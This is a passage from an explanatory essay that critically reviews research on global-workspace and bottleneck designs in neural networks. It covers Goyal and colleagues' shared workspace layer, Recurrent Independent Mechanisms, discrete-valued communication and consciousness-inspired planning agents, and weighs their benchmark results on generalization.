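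A shared format may also reduce the amount of training data needed. A direct translator between touch and sound needs examples that involve both. With a shared format, each module might learn to use the format from other examples, and touch and sound could then communicate without having been trained as a pair. This works only if the modules use the format in the same way.

The count assumes that every module needs to receive information from every other. If only 15 of the 90 directions are ever useful, direct links need 15 translators, fewer than the 20 needed for a shared channel. This is in some tension with the sparse factor graph, because a network may need fewer direct links when fewer variables depend on one another. The count also does not apply to an ordinary transformer, which uses the same weights to compute keys and values at every position. The positions already share a format,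 so there are no pairwise translators to eliminate.

This argument doesn't require the channel to be narrow. Ten modules need 20 translators whether the shared format has ten numbers or ten thousand, and a larger format loses less information. For example, tiny differences between two cameras' images indicate depth. A small general-purpose format would probably drop those differences, which no other module needs, so it would make sense to connect the cameras directly.

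Juliani and colleagues also value the workspace mainly for its common format, and they use it in a broader argument that the functions of consciousness support general intelligence. They combine global workspace theory with information generation theory, which holds that consciousness lets the brain generate coherent imagined experiences, and attention schema theory, which, as they describe it, explains how attention adapts to new situations. An agent with all three abilities could perform "mental time travel", in which it imagines itself taking part in past or future events. Many artificial agents already replay stored experiences as they learn, but mental time travel would also let an agent rehearse situations it has never been in. Juliani and colleagues predict that such an agent would almost certainly be more generally intelligent than the systems of 2022.

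The argument relies on matching each theory to existing AI methods that share some of its features and seem to generalize better than similar methods without them. This makes the connection plausible, but the methods being compared also differ in other ways, which could explain the better generalization. The argument also gives no reason to think that a small workspace would support mental time travel better than a large one.

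### Lost information

A basic result in information theory is that later processing cannot restore information that an earlier step has removed. Suppose a network must determine whether the number of houses with power on the street of ten is odd or even, but its bottleneck passes on the state of only nine. If the tenth is equally likely to be on or off, the network can do no better than guess. Adding more layers after the bottleneck or training the network for longer won't help.

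Defenders of workspaces can answer that the information is usually still available, because the specialists keep their own states and the network can refill the workspace at the next step. It could admit one house at a time along with a running tally, and have the answer after ten steps. The bottleneck then slows the network down without making it less accurate, provided that the network learns what to admit and in what order. But this weakens the compression argument, because a channel that carries only a few bits per step can carry many over a long run. If the network can eventually recover any detail, the channel no longer stops it from using details that it should have ignored.

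### More data and computation

Even if a bottleneck helps a small network, the benefit may not last. In *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), the AI researcher Rich Sutton argues that over 70 years general methods that exploit computation have beaten the alternatives by a large margin, because the cost of computation keeps falling exponentially. Researchers tend to work as if the amount of computation were fixed, which would make human knowledge one of the few ways to improve a system. But far more computation becomes available not long after a typical project ends. Sutton concludes that designers should leave out simple ideas about space, objects or symmetries and build in only "meta-methods" that can discover such structure.

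Under the compression bound, the advantage of compression shrinks as the training set grows. With all constants set to one, cutting the surplus from 40 bits to 10 lowers the limit on the gap by about 0.03 with 10,000 training examples, but by only about 0.003 with a million. At the larger scale, the advantage could easily be too small to justify discarding information that some test questions need.

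A workspace does not fit clearly on either side of Sutton's distinction between meta-methods and built-in knowledge. A shared memory that a network learns to read and write contains no facts about objects or space, so it could count as a meta-method. Fixing it at four slots is harder to defend as one, because the designer is building in a belief about how many things matter at once. The designer could let training determine the size instead. If training kept producing large workspaces when size carried no penalty, that would count against the claim that small ones are better for learning.

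More data also helps only if it contains what was missing. Another million examples of "walk twice" and "look twice" would not directly show a network what to do with "jump twice", although a broader dataset might. In *HOISTED/CROSSPOST* (2025), the economist Brad DeLong raises a related doubt. He accepts that general methods plus computation keep outperforming other approaches, but asks for what range of problems this holds, and suggests that the lesson may be different for tools that handle problems outside that range. Experiments are needed to determine whether unfamiliar combinations fall outside it.

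Finally, one can defend a workspace while accepting Sutton's premise. Computation has become cheaper but is not free, and pairwise attention still uses a lot of it on long texts. If a workspace does the same job with fewer comparisons, the developer can use the saved computation for a larger network or more data, as Sutton would recommend. A narrow channel might then be worth building even if it never improved what the network learned.

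## How does a shared workspace layer work, and what did its first tests show?

In *Coordination Among Neural Modules Through a Shared Global Workspace*, Goyal, Didolkar and colleagues (2021), including Bengio, built the shared channel as a layer that can replace pairwise attention in an existing network. They justify limiting which modules may write to the workspace in the same way as the consciousness prior, by an assumption about the joint distribution of high-level concepts.

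The layer works with any network made of specialists. An image transformer cuts a picture into square patches and keeps a vector for each, so every patch position is a specialist. In a modular recurrent network, which processes a video or game one frame at a time, the specialists are modules with their own states. Goyal and colleagues expected specialists with a workspace to divide the work more clearly, and to coordinate better than they would through messages between pairs.

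### Writing, keeping and reading

Let *h*ₖ be the vector of specialist *k* and *m*ⱼ the vector in slot *j*. At each stage, which is a layer in a transformer or a time step in a recurrent network, the specialists first write to the slots. Writing is ordinary attention in which the slots supply the queries and the specialists supply the keys and values. The network gives each specialist *k* a score *s*ⱼₖ for each slot *j*, and a function called softmax turns the scores for each slot into weights:

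*w*ⱼₖ = exp(*s*ⱼₖ) / Σᵢ exp(*s*ⱼᵢ).

The weighted average of the specialists' values is the candidate for the slot's new contents:

*c*ⱼ = Σₖ *w*ⱼₖ × (value of specialist *k*).

The specialists compete for each slot because their weights must add up to one, so a larger weight for one leaves less for the others. If three patches score 2, 1 and 0, their weights are 67%, 24% and 9%. In this soft competition, even the patch with the lowest score contributes to the slot. Goyal and colleagues also tried a stricter version, top-*k*, which admits only the *k* specialists with the highest scores. With *k* = 2, the same patches would get 73%, 27% and 0%.

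The network does not simply overwrite the slot with the candidate. It combines the two through gates, which Goyal and colleagues took from an earlier memory network by Santoro and others:

new *m*ⱼ = *I* × tanh(*c*ⱼ) + *F* × old *m*ⱼ.

Tanh squashes each entry into the range from −1 to 1. The input gate *I* and the forget gate *F* each hold a number between 0 and 1 for every entry, which the network computes from the slot's old contents and an average over all the specialists. Suppose a slot entry is 0.5, the squashed candidate is 0.8, the input gate is 0.2 and the forget gate is 0.9. The new entry is 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.61, so most of the old content survives. The slots carry over to the next stage, so a forget gate close to 1 can preserve information from the first layer to the last.

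In the reading step the roles are reversed. Each specialist supplies a query and each slot supplies a key and a value. The specialist adds what it reads to its own state:

new *h*ₖ = *h*ₖ + Σⱼ *r*ₖⱼ × (value of slot *j*),

where the weights *r*ₖⱼ for one specialist add up to one across the slots. Every specialist reads, including those that failed to write. Each then processes its own vector separately before the next stage begins.

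The number and length of the slots set the capacity of this channel, and top-*k* adds strict selection. The broadcast is looser than in Baars's theory because specialists all have access to the same slots but weight them differently, so two specialists can receive different mixtures. This is closer to the blackboard that inspired Baars than to one identical signal sent to everyone.

Goyal and colleagues give two reasons to expect a shared workspace to work better than pairwise attention. First, each slot mixes information from several specialists, so a specialist that reads it can receive information that depends on many of them at once. Second, the slots persist and supply the queries for writing, so the information already stored in them affects what is written next. The Set Transformer, an earlier design, also passes information through a small set of vectors, but its queries for gathering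 information are fixed after training.

### The number of comparisons

An image from Sort-of-CLEVR, one of the test tasks, measures 75 pixels on each side. If the network cuts it into squares of five pixels, there are 15 × 15 = 225 patches. Pairwise attention scores every patch against every patch, which takes 225 × 225 = 50,625 scores. Transformers run several attention calculations side by side, called heads, and each head needs this many. With eight slots, writing takes 8 × 225 = 1,800 scores and reading takes another 1,800, or 3,600 per head. (In some versions the slots also compare themselves with their own old contents, which adds 64.)

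In general, connecting *n* specialists in pairs takes *n*² scores, and connecting them through *m* slots takes 2*nm*, so the workspace needs fewer scores only if there are more than twice as many specialists as slots. The table applies this to three of the tasks, each with eight slots. It leaves out the one or two extra vectors that hold the question and the answer.

| Task | Inputs | Pairwise scores | Workspace scores |
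|---|---|---|---|
| Triangle detection | 256 patches | 65,536 | 4,096 |
| Sort-of-CLEVR | 225 patches | 50,625 | 3,600 |
| CATER object tracking | 10 video segments | 100 | 160 |

On CATER, the workspace requires more comparisons than the attention it replaces. It requires fewer on the other two tasks, but the whole network's computation falls by a smaller percentage than the number of comparisons does, because each specialist's own calculations take the same amount of computation in both designs.

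The workspace does not reduce computation in the version that generates sequences. A network that predicts the next word or pixel must not receive information from later ones, which a single workspace for the whole sequence would provide. Goyal and colleagues therefore keep a separate workspace for each position. They divide the vector at each position among four modules, and the workspace connects only those four. Information still travels between positions through pairwise attention, so the number of comparisons still grows with the square of the sequence length. Within a position, four modules and two slots need 2 × 4 × 2 = 16 scores, the same number as pairwise attention among the four modules.

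### Tasks that need only a few inputs

Goyal and colleagues tested the layer mainly on tasks they expected to suit it. In triangle detection, each image contains three clusters of points, and the network has to decide whether they form an equilateral triangle. Only the patches that contain points matter. Trained on 50,000 images, transformers with an eight-slot workspace learned faster than a transformer with pairwise attention and were more accurate on test images. They also beat the Set Transformer by a wide margin.

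Each Sort-of-CLEVR image shows six simple shapes in different colours. Some questions about the image concern one object, such as whether the green one is on the left. Others concern how objects relate, such as "What is the shape of the object closest to the red object?" The transformers with a workspace again learned faster and did better on both kinds of question.

Goyal and colleagues ran two ablations on this task. Resetting the slots at every layer, so that nothing persisted, made learning much slower. Replacing the workspace with two rounds of pairwise attention per layer substantially lowered performance. The second ablation matters because a workspace uses two attention steps, writing and reading, and a baseline with only one could perform worse for that reason alone.

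Their explanation for the second result is less convincing. They argue that without a global channel, nothing makes the specialists send messages in a common format, but the positions of a transformer already share one. The ablation shows that doubling the attention does not reproduce the benefit, but it does not identify which feature of the workspace produces it.

In a third comparison, which bears more directly on the bottleneck, Goyal and colleagues trained a model with both the workspace and pairwise attention in every layer. It did worse than a model with only the workspace. If the workspace helped only by adding a route for information, keeping pairwise attention should have done no harm. The result suggests that restricting the exchange of information improved learning on this task, although the combined network may also have been harder to train for other reasons.

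"Better" here means better on new images with familiar kinds of question. Willems, Sun and Schuller (2026), in *Exploring Synchrony for Communication in Modular Neural Networks*, point out that Sort-of-CLEVR does not test systematic generalization. Its questions are fixed codes that do not combine, and the standard test set contains no combinations that were absent from training. Triangle detection has the same limitation because its test images are of the same sort as its training images.

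CATER consists of videos of objects moving on a grid of 36 squares. One object, the target, may disappear under another, and the network has to predict which square the target is in at the end of the video. Top-1 accuracy is the percentage of videos for which the network's top prediction is correct. The transformer with pairwise attention had a top-1 accuracy of 70.83 ± 0.44%. The workspace raised this to 71.33 ± 0.34% with soft competition and to 71.07 ± 0.04% when only five specialists could write to it.

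The larger gain is only 0.50 points, and the margin of error on that difference is about 0.56 points if the two scores' margins are independent. Goyal and colleagues nevertheless take these figures as confirmation of their hypothesis. A larger transformer with separate weights for each layer and no workspace scored 88.33 on top-5 accuracy, level with the soft workspace's 88.3 and slightly below the top-*k* version's 88.6 ± 0.49.

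CATER is also a poor test of a bottleneck. The researchers kept every sixth frame of a 300-frame video and merged those 50 frames in groups of five, so the transformer received only ten items, which eight slots hardly restrict. In the same comparison, the Set Transformer scored 65.3, more than five points below plain pairwise attention. That gap is much larger than the margins of error, so passing information through a few vectors can easily do harm. The workspace may have avoided this loss because its slots persist, but the two designs differ in other ways too.

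### The effect of the number of slots

In the bouncing-balls experiment, a network receives video of balls colliding inside a box and predicts the next frame. Goyal and colleagues started from SCOFF, one of their earlier modular networks, and replaced its pairwise communication with workspaces of different capacities. They measured prediction error and how cleanly the network assigned different balls to different modules. They scored this separation with the adjusted Rand index (ARI), which is 1 for a perfect grouping and about 0 for a random one.

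| Slots | Separation (ARI, higher is better) | Prediction error (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| No workspace | 0.276 | 0.083 |
| 2 | 0.154 | 0.135 |
| 4 | 0.487 | 0.059 |
| 5 | 0.915 | 0.035 |
| 8 | 0.891 | 0.039 |
| 10 | 0.351 | 0.080 |

The table gives the paper's most direct evidence that capacity matters. All slots share the same weight matrices for writing and reading, so the networks in the table differ in little except the size of the channel. Both measures improve up to five slots and are much worse at ten.

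The drop at two slots may occur because the channel is too small to carry the information the modules need to exchange. Lack of room cannot explain the drop at ten, because a network with ten slots could in principle leave two unused and do whatever the network with eight does. The extra slots must have made a good solution harder to find in training. The machine learning proposals depend on this kind of effect, in which a limit improves what the network learns.

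But the evidence comes from one task and one kind of network, and the fall between eight slots and ten is so steep that it might be a quirk of training. A gradual decline over larger sizes would look more like the effect of a loosened constraint, so results for 12, 16 and 32 slots would help to tell these explanations apart. The dataset also has versions with three, four, and six to eight balls, and the table does not identify which was used, so readers cannot check whether the best size follows the number of objects.

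The curve also shows that the benefit depends heavily on the workspace's size. Two slots were worse than no workspace, and ten were only a little better. The theory doesn't predict that five would be best, so a designer has to train several networks to find the right number. That search uses computation, so a matched baseline should get the same number of tuning attempts. The designer should also choose the size using data other than the final test set, or the winning size will look better than it is.

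In another bouncing-balls test, the researchers added the workspace to Recurrent Independent Mechanisms, a network of modules that compete for input and communicate in pairs. The network saw ten frames and then predicted the next 35 from its own output. Over five training runs with different random starting points, the workspace version was more accurate than the original. Its advantage was larger later in the prediction and in scenes with more balls, where the network has to keep more collisions consistent with one another.

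### Games, digits and text

To test transfer, Goyal and colleagues trained ten-module agents on one of three Atari games and then on one of 12 others, which gives 36 pairs of games. The researchers divided the score of the agent with a workspace by the score of the agent without one. The median ratio was 1.13 on the first game and 1.11 on the second, and the means were slightly higher.

The paper attributes this to two kinds of transfer: skills from the first game helped with the second, and learning the second erased less of what was learned in the first. The ratios alone cannot establish either, because an agent that is 10% better at Atari overall would produce much the same figures. Ruling this out requires agents that learn the second game from scratch. The 36 pairs also share only three starting games, so they are less independent than they seem. Still, a consistent gain of more than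 10% is more impressive than the CATER result.

The remaining experiments use the version for sequences. MultiMNIST images contain four handwritten digits side by side, chosen independently, and the network generates each image pixel by pixel. Goyal and colleagues compared three networks with 1 million to 1.8 million parameters. The loss, a measure of prediction error, was 0.000058 for an ordinary transformer, 0.000050 for one divided into four modules that communicate in pairs, and 0.000042 when those modules communicated through a workspace. Each figure is the network's lowest test loss in 20 passes through the data, which favours networks whose test loss fluctuates more.

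The workspace also changed how the modules divided the work. One module handled the digits near the middle of each column, another the background between neighbouring digits, and another the background above and below, whereas without the workspace one module was active for every pixel. This fits the prediction that a workspace encourages specialization.

On WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles with more than 100 million words, the modular transformer predicted text poorly, and adding a workspace improved it throughout training. The strict version, in which only two of the four modules could write, did best. On CATER the soft version did slightly better, so the experiments do not settle whether strict selection helps. The text experiment also did not include an ordinary transformer for comparison, so it shows that a workspace improved a weak design, but not that it produced a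 competitive language model.

Low capacity is unlikely to explain the gains on MultiMNIST and WikiText-103. In both models, the workspace holds twice as many numbers as the modules that use it, so it isn't a bottleneck. In the text model, the four modules at a position hold 1,024 numbers in total and the two slots hold 2,048. In the MultiMNIST model, the modules hold 160 and the slots hold 320. The gains may instead come from the memory that persists across layers, from the gates, or from the limit on which modules write.

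All these networks are small by current standards. The transformers for triangles and Sort-of-CLEVR have four layers with vectors of 256 numbers, and the one for CATER has six layers with vectors of 512.

### An independent test

In *Associative Transformer*, Sun, Ochiai and colleagues (2023) reimplemented the workspace layer with its designers' recommended settings to compare it with their own design. They also compared the layer with vision transformers, the standard image models with pairwise attention. The table gives accuracy in per cent on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two similar sets of photographs with 10 and 100 categories.

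| Model | Parameters (millions) | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Triangles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace, 4 layers with shared weights | 2.2 | 75.3 | 43.9 | 91.7 |
| Workspace, 8 layers with separate weights | 16.6 | 72.5 | 51.7 | 81.8 |
| Vision transformer, 2 layers | 14.9 | 79.5 | 53.2 | 99.5 |
| Vision transformer, 12 layers | 85.7 | 83.8 | 57.9 | 99.6 |

Comparing the first and last rows puts the workspace network at a disadvantage, because it has about one fortieth of the parameters. The second and third rows are a fairer comparison. With slightly more parameters than the two-layer vision transformer, the workspace network did worse on all three tasks, though it used only about a third of the computation. Making the workspace network larger improved its results on CIFAR-100 but worsened them on the other two tasks.

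The triangle result contradicts the original paper, in which the workspace won. The number of image patches may be part of the reason. Goyal and colleagues cut each image into 256 patches, while the settings that Sun and colleagues list for this task produce only four. If Sun and colleagues used those settings for every model, a workspace had almost nothing to select from. A narrow channel may also suit photographs less well than triangles, because evidence about a photograph's category can be spread over most of the picture.

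Sun and colleagues' tests on Sort-of-CLEVR supported the original finding. The workspace network answered 73.4% of relational questions correctly, against 63.4% for the 12-layer vision transformer and 51.8% for the two-layer one. It was slightly worse on questions about single objects, at 96.3% against 99.7% for the larger transformer. Sun and colleagues had no stake in the older layer's success, which makes the relational result more credible. Both results are consistent with a workspace improving accuracy when the answer depends on a few objects and reducing it when the answer does not.

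### Later versions

The design that Sun and colleagues were promoting, the Associative Transformer, keeps pairwise attention and adds a different kind of workspace after it. The workspace gathers patches from many images at once. For CIFAR, 512 images with 64 patches each give a pool of 32,768, and attention selects 512 of these to write to a memory of 32 slots. Each slot holds only 32 numbers, compared with 768 for a patch. The memory changes slowly:

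new memory = 0.9 × old memory + 0.1 × selected information,

after which the network rescales each slot to a length of one. A penalty in training discourages the slots from all selecting the same patches. Each patch then reads the memory through a Hopfield network, a kind of memory that moves an input towards the stored patterns it most resembles.

With two layers, the design scored 83.3% on CIFAR-10, almost four points above a vision transformer of the same depth, which had 0.9 million fewer parameters. With six layers, it slightly beat the 12-layer vision transformer while using about half the parameters and computation. On relational Sort-of-CLEVR questions, the two-layer version scored 76.8%.

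When Sun and colleagues let every patch in the pool contribute instead of selecting 512, accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell to 75.4%, below the 79.5% of a network with no workspace. This ablation seems to favour a bottleneck, but it is weak evidence about the parts of a single image, because the pool mixes hundreds of unrelated photographs and averaging over all of them would be expected to do harm. Removing the pairwise attention instead lowered accuracy even more, to 72.7%, so the workspace could not replace it.

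The memory also seems to do little to pass messages within an image. Sun and colleagues describe it as frozen after training. When they switched off the bottleneck attention at test time and kept only the retrieval of stored patterns, accuracy fell by less than 0.1 points on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and triangles, and from 76.8% to 75.2% on relational questions. The memory works largely as a store of patterns common to many images. That may be useful, but it is very different from Baars's global workspace, in which specialists learn what the others have just found.

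Other researchers have changed what communicates through the workspace or how messages are routed. In *Coordinating Policies Among Multiple Agents via an Intelligent Communication Channel* (2022), the specialists are whole agents that read from a shared workspace and compete to write to it. SyncNet, a network by Willems and colleagues, sends all messages through one channel and gives each module a phase, which is a direction in an abstract space. A module receives most from modules whose phases align with its own. Willems and colleagues report that SyncNet is competitive on Sort-of-CLEVR but behind the strongest models with pairwise attention. They also trained a version that routes messages by content, as Goyal's workspace does, and it performed just as well as the one with phases.

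In *Causal Latent Workspaces for Looped Transformers*, Zaznov (2026) added a workspace to a language model, a transformer that applies the same block of layers four times. Before each pass, the network builds four slots for every position in the text. Each slot is a running summary of the text up to that point, with a gate controlling how much each earlier position contributes. The position reads a weighted mixture of its four slots before ordinary attention runs.

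Zaznov's experiments are better controlled than most in this area. They compared six architectures on three collections of text, at two sizes, with three runs each. Zaznov kept the number of parameters nearly equal by narrowing another part of the network that had the workspace. The experiments measured perplexity, which is lower when a model gives higher probability to the text that follows. At 101.7 million parameters, the workspace lowered perplexity by 1.06%, 0.73% and 1.01% relative to the best alternative on each collection, and its perplexity was lower in all nine comparisons between runs. At 0.9 million parameters, it lowered perplexity by 5.1% and 2.2% on two collections but did worse on the third.

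These gains are small but consistent. However, the workspace adds calculations that the other networks do not have, and Zaznov did not match total computation across the networks. Zaznov had also used results on the evaluation texts to guide the design before the final runs, which gives the workspace some advantage over the controls.

Zaznov's results also differ from those of Goyal and colleagues on persistence. Letting the slots keep part of their contents from one round to the next changed Zaznov's perplexity by less than 0.1% in either direction, whereas Goyal and colleagues found that resetting the slots slowed learning considerably on Sort-of-CLEVR. The difference makes sense if persistence matters mainly when the workspace is the only route between specialists. Zaznov's network keeps full pairwise attention, and its positions carry their own states from round to round, so the slots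 add summaries without restricting communication between positions.

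## Do such bottlenecks help with new combinations and unfamiliar situations?

The first tests of the workspace layer mostly used new examples of familiar kinds, but proponents expect a bottleneck to help most when the test differs systematically from the training data. Researchers can create such a difference, called a distribution shift, by lengthening the sequences, changing the number of objects in a scene, adding distracting objects, or combining familiar parts in new ways, as in "jump twice". A network that copes with one of these changes may fail on another.

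### Keeping most modules inactive

In *Recurrent Independent Mechanisms*, Goyal, Lamb and colleagues (2019) split a recurrent network into modules with their own states and weights, and let only some of them act at each time step. This network was one of those later given a workspace, but it originally had none. The researchers reasoned that most processes in the world run independently most of the time, like two balls that strongly affect each other only when they collide. A change in one process should therefore not disturb the modules that model the others.

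At each step, the network adds a blank element (a row of zeros) to the current input. Every module forms a query from its own state and spreads attention over the real elements and the blank, with weights that add up to one. If nothing in the input is relevant to a module, it puts most of its weight on the blank. Suppose six modules put weights of 0.9, 0.2, 0.6, 0.3, 0.8 and 0.7 on the blank, and the network activates three. It activates the second, third and fourth, which have the lowest weights. These modules read the input and update their states, while the others keep theirs unchanged. Each active module then reads from the states of all the modules, including the inactive ones, and adds the result to its own state. The design selects modules but doesn't broadcast to them, since there is no shared store and the inactive modules receive nothing.

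In the copying test, a network receives ten digits, then a run of blank steps, and then has to reproduce the digits. The blank run lasted 50 steps in training and 200 in the test. The modular network, with 600 units divided among six modules, still had an error of 0.00 in the test. An LSTM with 600 units, the standard recurrent network of the time, had also learned the training length perfectly, but its error rose to 3.56. A transformer's error was 0.54. The relational memory core, a recurrent network whose memory slots all exchange information at every step, was the closest competitor, with an error of 0.13.

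The researchers also varied how many modules were active. In a network of nine modules, the test error was zero or almost zero with three to six active, then rose to 0.07 with seven, 0.10 with eight and 0.24 with nine. Networks of 16 and 24 modules also did well over a wide range and got worse only when nearly all their modules were active. One would expect a gradual rise like this if loosening the limit removed its benefit. It is more convincing evidence than the abrupt drop between eight and ten slots in the later bouncing-balls experiment.

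However, the limit explains only a small part of the advantage over the LSTM. With all nine modules active, the error was still far below 3.56. Even a network with a single module, which has nothing to select, had an error of 0.2. Unlike an LSTM, that module can read its own state through attention, which may explain much of the advantage. The pattern is inconsistent, though, since networks with two to six modules and no competition for the input had errors between 0.7 and 2.9.

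In a second test, the network reads a handwritten digit one pixel at a time and has to name it. Goyal and colleagues trained it on images of 14 × 14 pixels and tested it on larger ones, which contain longer stretches of empty background. The table shows percentage accuracy, averaged over three runs.

| Network | 16 × 16 | 19 × 19 | 24 × 24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 of 6 modules active | 90.0 | 73.4 | 38.1 |
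| 5 of 6 modules active | 88.3 | 43.1 | 22.1 |
| 6 of 6 modules active | 85.5 | 56.2 | 30.9 |
| LSTM, 600 units | 84.5 | 52.2 | 21.9 |
| Relational memory core | 89.6 | 54.2 | 27.8 |
| Transformer | 91.2 | 51.6 | 22.9 |

With four active modules, the network beat every competitor by at least 19 points on the 19 × 19 images. With five, it did worse on the larger images than the other two versions, although it should have fallen between them if limiting activity helped steadily. Three runs may be too few to average out the noise, but either way the large lead depends on choosing four active modules.

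A test with a simulated running robot separates the effect of the limit from that of the rest of the design more clearly. The networks learned to imitate an expert from rendered images, and the researchers then disturbed the robot's joints in ways absent from training. Without disturbance, all versions earned between 5,300 and 5,500 points. With it, the LSTM fell to 2,500, while the modular network with three of its six modules active fell only to 3,800. With all six active, the modular network fell to 2,700, losing most of its lead over the LSTM. A version without competition for the input fell to 3,200, losing nearly half of that lead.

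Goyal and colleagues also changed the number of objects. They trained networks on videos of four bouncing balls and tested them on six to eight, and vice versa. The modular network predicted the motion better than an LSTM in both directions, and doubling the LSTM from 256 to 512 units hardly changed the gap. In another task, an agent had to fetch a particular object from among distractors. With kinds of distractor that the agent had never encountered, the modular version no longer succeeded every time but still did much better than the LSTM.

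The paper concludes that its results help to validate the consciousness prior. The results do support the idea that a network handles irrelevant changes better if those changes leave most of its state unaffected. But Bengio's prior concerns how many variables a useful statement involves, while these experiments limit how many modules are active, and each module can hold 100 numbers.

### Messages from a learned codebook

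Another way to narrow a channel is to restrict what its messages can be. Liu, Lamb and colleagues (2021), in *Discrete-Valued Neural Communication*, compare this to human language, where two people with different notions of a cat can still communicate using the shared word.

Their method cuts each message into *G* segments and replaces each segment with the nearest entry in a codebook, a list of *L* vectors that the network learns along with its other weights. Suppose the codebook contains (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−1, 0), and a module sends the message (0.9, 0.1, −0.2, 1.1). The first half is closest to (1, 0) and the second to (0, 1), so the receiver gets (1, 0, 0, 1). Small variations in the original message disappear. This codebook allows only 3² = 9 different messages, but 30 entries and 15 segments would allow 30¹⁵, or about 10²². Training pulls the chosen entries and the segments they replace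 towards each other.

Liu and colleagues prove an upper limit on how far an average measured on *n* examples can stray from the true average. Without a codebook, the main term in this limit depends on *m* ln(4√(*nm*)), where *m* is the length of the message. With a codebook, it depends on *G* ln *L*, where *G* is the number of segments in the message and *L* is the number of codebook entries. For a message of 100 numbers and 10,000 examples, the first quantity is about 829. With 15 segments and 30 entries, the second is about 51. The limit depends on the square root of these quantities, so the codebook cuts the main term to about a quarter. But the theorem assumes that all the examples come from one distribution, so it gives no guarantee under a shift. The compression bound later published by Kawaguchi, who worked on both papers, makes the same assumption.

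Liu and colleagues tested the codebook on shifted inputs by adding it to existing networks and leaving the rest unchanged. In one experiment, they trained a graph network to predict how objects in a small grid would move when pushed, using scenes with five objects, and tested it on scenes with three and two. In another, it predicted the motion of three balls whose sizes differed from those in training. The codebook improved the predictions in both. Adding it to Recurrent Independent Mechanisms also helped with sums that had longer gaps than in training and helped moderately with digits of unfamiliar sizes.

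The paper reports exact scores for eight Atari games, in which the network predicted the next movement and the test sequences began at a different frame from the training ones. The average score was higher with the codebook in every game, rising from 0.144 to 0.297 in Pong and from 0.046 to 0.082 in Space Invaders. The paper claims a statistically significant improvement in six games and a marginal one in the other two, but only five games have a *p*-value below the usual threshold of 0.05. For Boxing the value is 0.69, so chance alone would often produce a difference that large. Starting from a different frame is also a mild shift, since the objects and rules stay the same.

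The largest improvement for transformers, from 76% to 88% on one kind of Sort-of-CLEVR question, was measured on ordinary test images, so it doesn't show whether bottlenecks help in unfamiliar situations.

An ablation supports placing the restriction on communication between modules. On the addition task, making the inputs or the updates to the modules' states discrete helped much less than making the communication discrete. In the graph network, making the links discrete before the network combined them gave much worse and less consistent results than doing so afterwards. The improvement also held over a wide range of codebook sizes and numbers of segments, whereas capacity should probably matter more if low capacity were the main cause. Another explanation, that a shared vocabulary removes small variations, fits the results at least as well.

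Liu and colleagues chose tasks in which communication matters and a discrete code suits the content of the messages. They acknowledge that the method can restrict what a network can compute. Their results show what a codebook can do under these favourable conditions, but not whether it would help when messages have to carry fine differences.

### Planning with a few objects at a time

Zhao, Liu and colleagues, including Bengio, built a planning agent that uses a learned model of its environment to predict the results of its actions (*A Consciousness-Inspired Planning Agent for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, 2021). The agent makes each prediction from a small part of what it represents. Of the designs in this section, it comes closest to Bengio's division between a large representation state and a small conscious state.

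The agent has to cross an 8 × 8 grid and reach a goal on the far side without stepping into lava. It represents each of the 64 cells with a vector. An attention step selects eight of these vectors based on the action the agent is considering. A model predicts how the eight will change, and a second attention step copies the changes back into the full set. The agent can simulate up to five steps before it moves. It then takes the first action on the most promising path.

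Zhao and colleagues generated a new grid for every training episode, with a 35% chance of lava in each available cell. For the test, they kept the rules of movement the same but rotated the layout by 90 degrees, so the agent had to travel between the top and bottom edges instead of the left and right ones. They also set the chance of lava to 25%, 35%, 45% or 55%.

The main baseline was the same agent without the bottleneck, which predicts changes to all 64 cells together. On grids like those in training, the two agents learned equally well, and so did a third that did not plan. On the rotated grids, the agent with the bottleneck reached the goal more often than the others at every lava density, over 20 training runs for each agent. At the 35% density, agents with bottlenecks of 2, 4, 8 and 16 objects all beat the agent without one, and sizes 4 and 8 did best. The agent with the bottleneck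 also did better when every cell had a random, distracting colour, and when the task required fetching a key before opening a chest. As the grid grew from 6 × 6 to 10 × 10, the success rate of the agent with the bottleneck fell more slowly than that of the agent without one.

This is better evidence for a bottleneck than most of the workspace results, because the two agents share most of their design, perform equally well on familiar grids and differ on unfamiliar ones. However, agents with the bottleneck had an additional training signal, which rewarded the network for working out from the selected objects which action had led from one state to the next. This signal improved results on the rotated grids, especially for small bottlenecks. If the other agent lacked it, part of the difference comes from the signal.

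The task also suits the bottleneck unusually well. When an agent steps forward in a grid, the result depends on the agent, the cell in front of it, and sometimes whether the agent has a key. Each result involves only a few objects, as the consciousness prior assumes, and the input already separates those objects into cells. The experiment shows that a bottleneck can help when this assumption is true, but not how often it is true in other tasks. Zhao and colleagues tested only grid worlds and warn that the architecture can need careful tuning for new environments.

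Their next agent, Skipper, also divides a long journey into short ones (Zhao, Alver and colleagues, 2023, *Consciousness-Inspired Spatio-Temporal Abstractions for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*). It generates a set of checkpoints, such as positions in a maze, and estimates the distance and reward between each pair. These form a small graph, which the agent uses to find a route before it works out the individual steps. Attention selects a few regions of the maze for each estimate, so the estimate for a path along the left side need not depend on the lava on the right.

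The researchers trained Skipper on 50 fixed mazes of 12 × 12 cells, with a 40% chance of lava in each cell, and tested it on new mazes with chances of 25%, 35%, 45% and 55%. An agent with Skipper's basic network but no planning did well on the training mazes and badly on the new ones, which suggests that it had memorized the training mazes. Skipper did significantly better on the new mazes, and also beat two other planning agents, LEAP and Director. These comparisons change many things at once, so they are weaker evidence about the bottleneck than the 2021 experiment. Zhao and colleagues report that, in separate ablations, selecting a few regions was crucial as they scaled the agent up.

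Skipper's advantage over the agent that did no planning depended on how many mazes the agents trained on. When every training episode used a new maze, that agent did about as well as Skipper. Zhao and colleagues point out that an endless supply of new training environments is rarely available outside simulations. But where it is available, a simpler network can learn enough from the variety to do without Skipper's design.

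Skipper also tended to pursue checkpoints that could not exist, so limiting an agent to a few things at a time does not ensure that those things are possible. In a doctoral thesis on this series of agents, *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, Zhao (2025) finds that most planning agents that generate their own targets have the same problem with infeasible ones. Adding a component that learns to reject infeasible targets significantly improved several kinds of agents. This component resembles Bengio's verifier, except that it judges targets in advance.

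### Learned specialization

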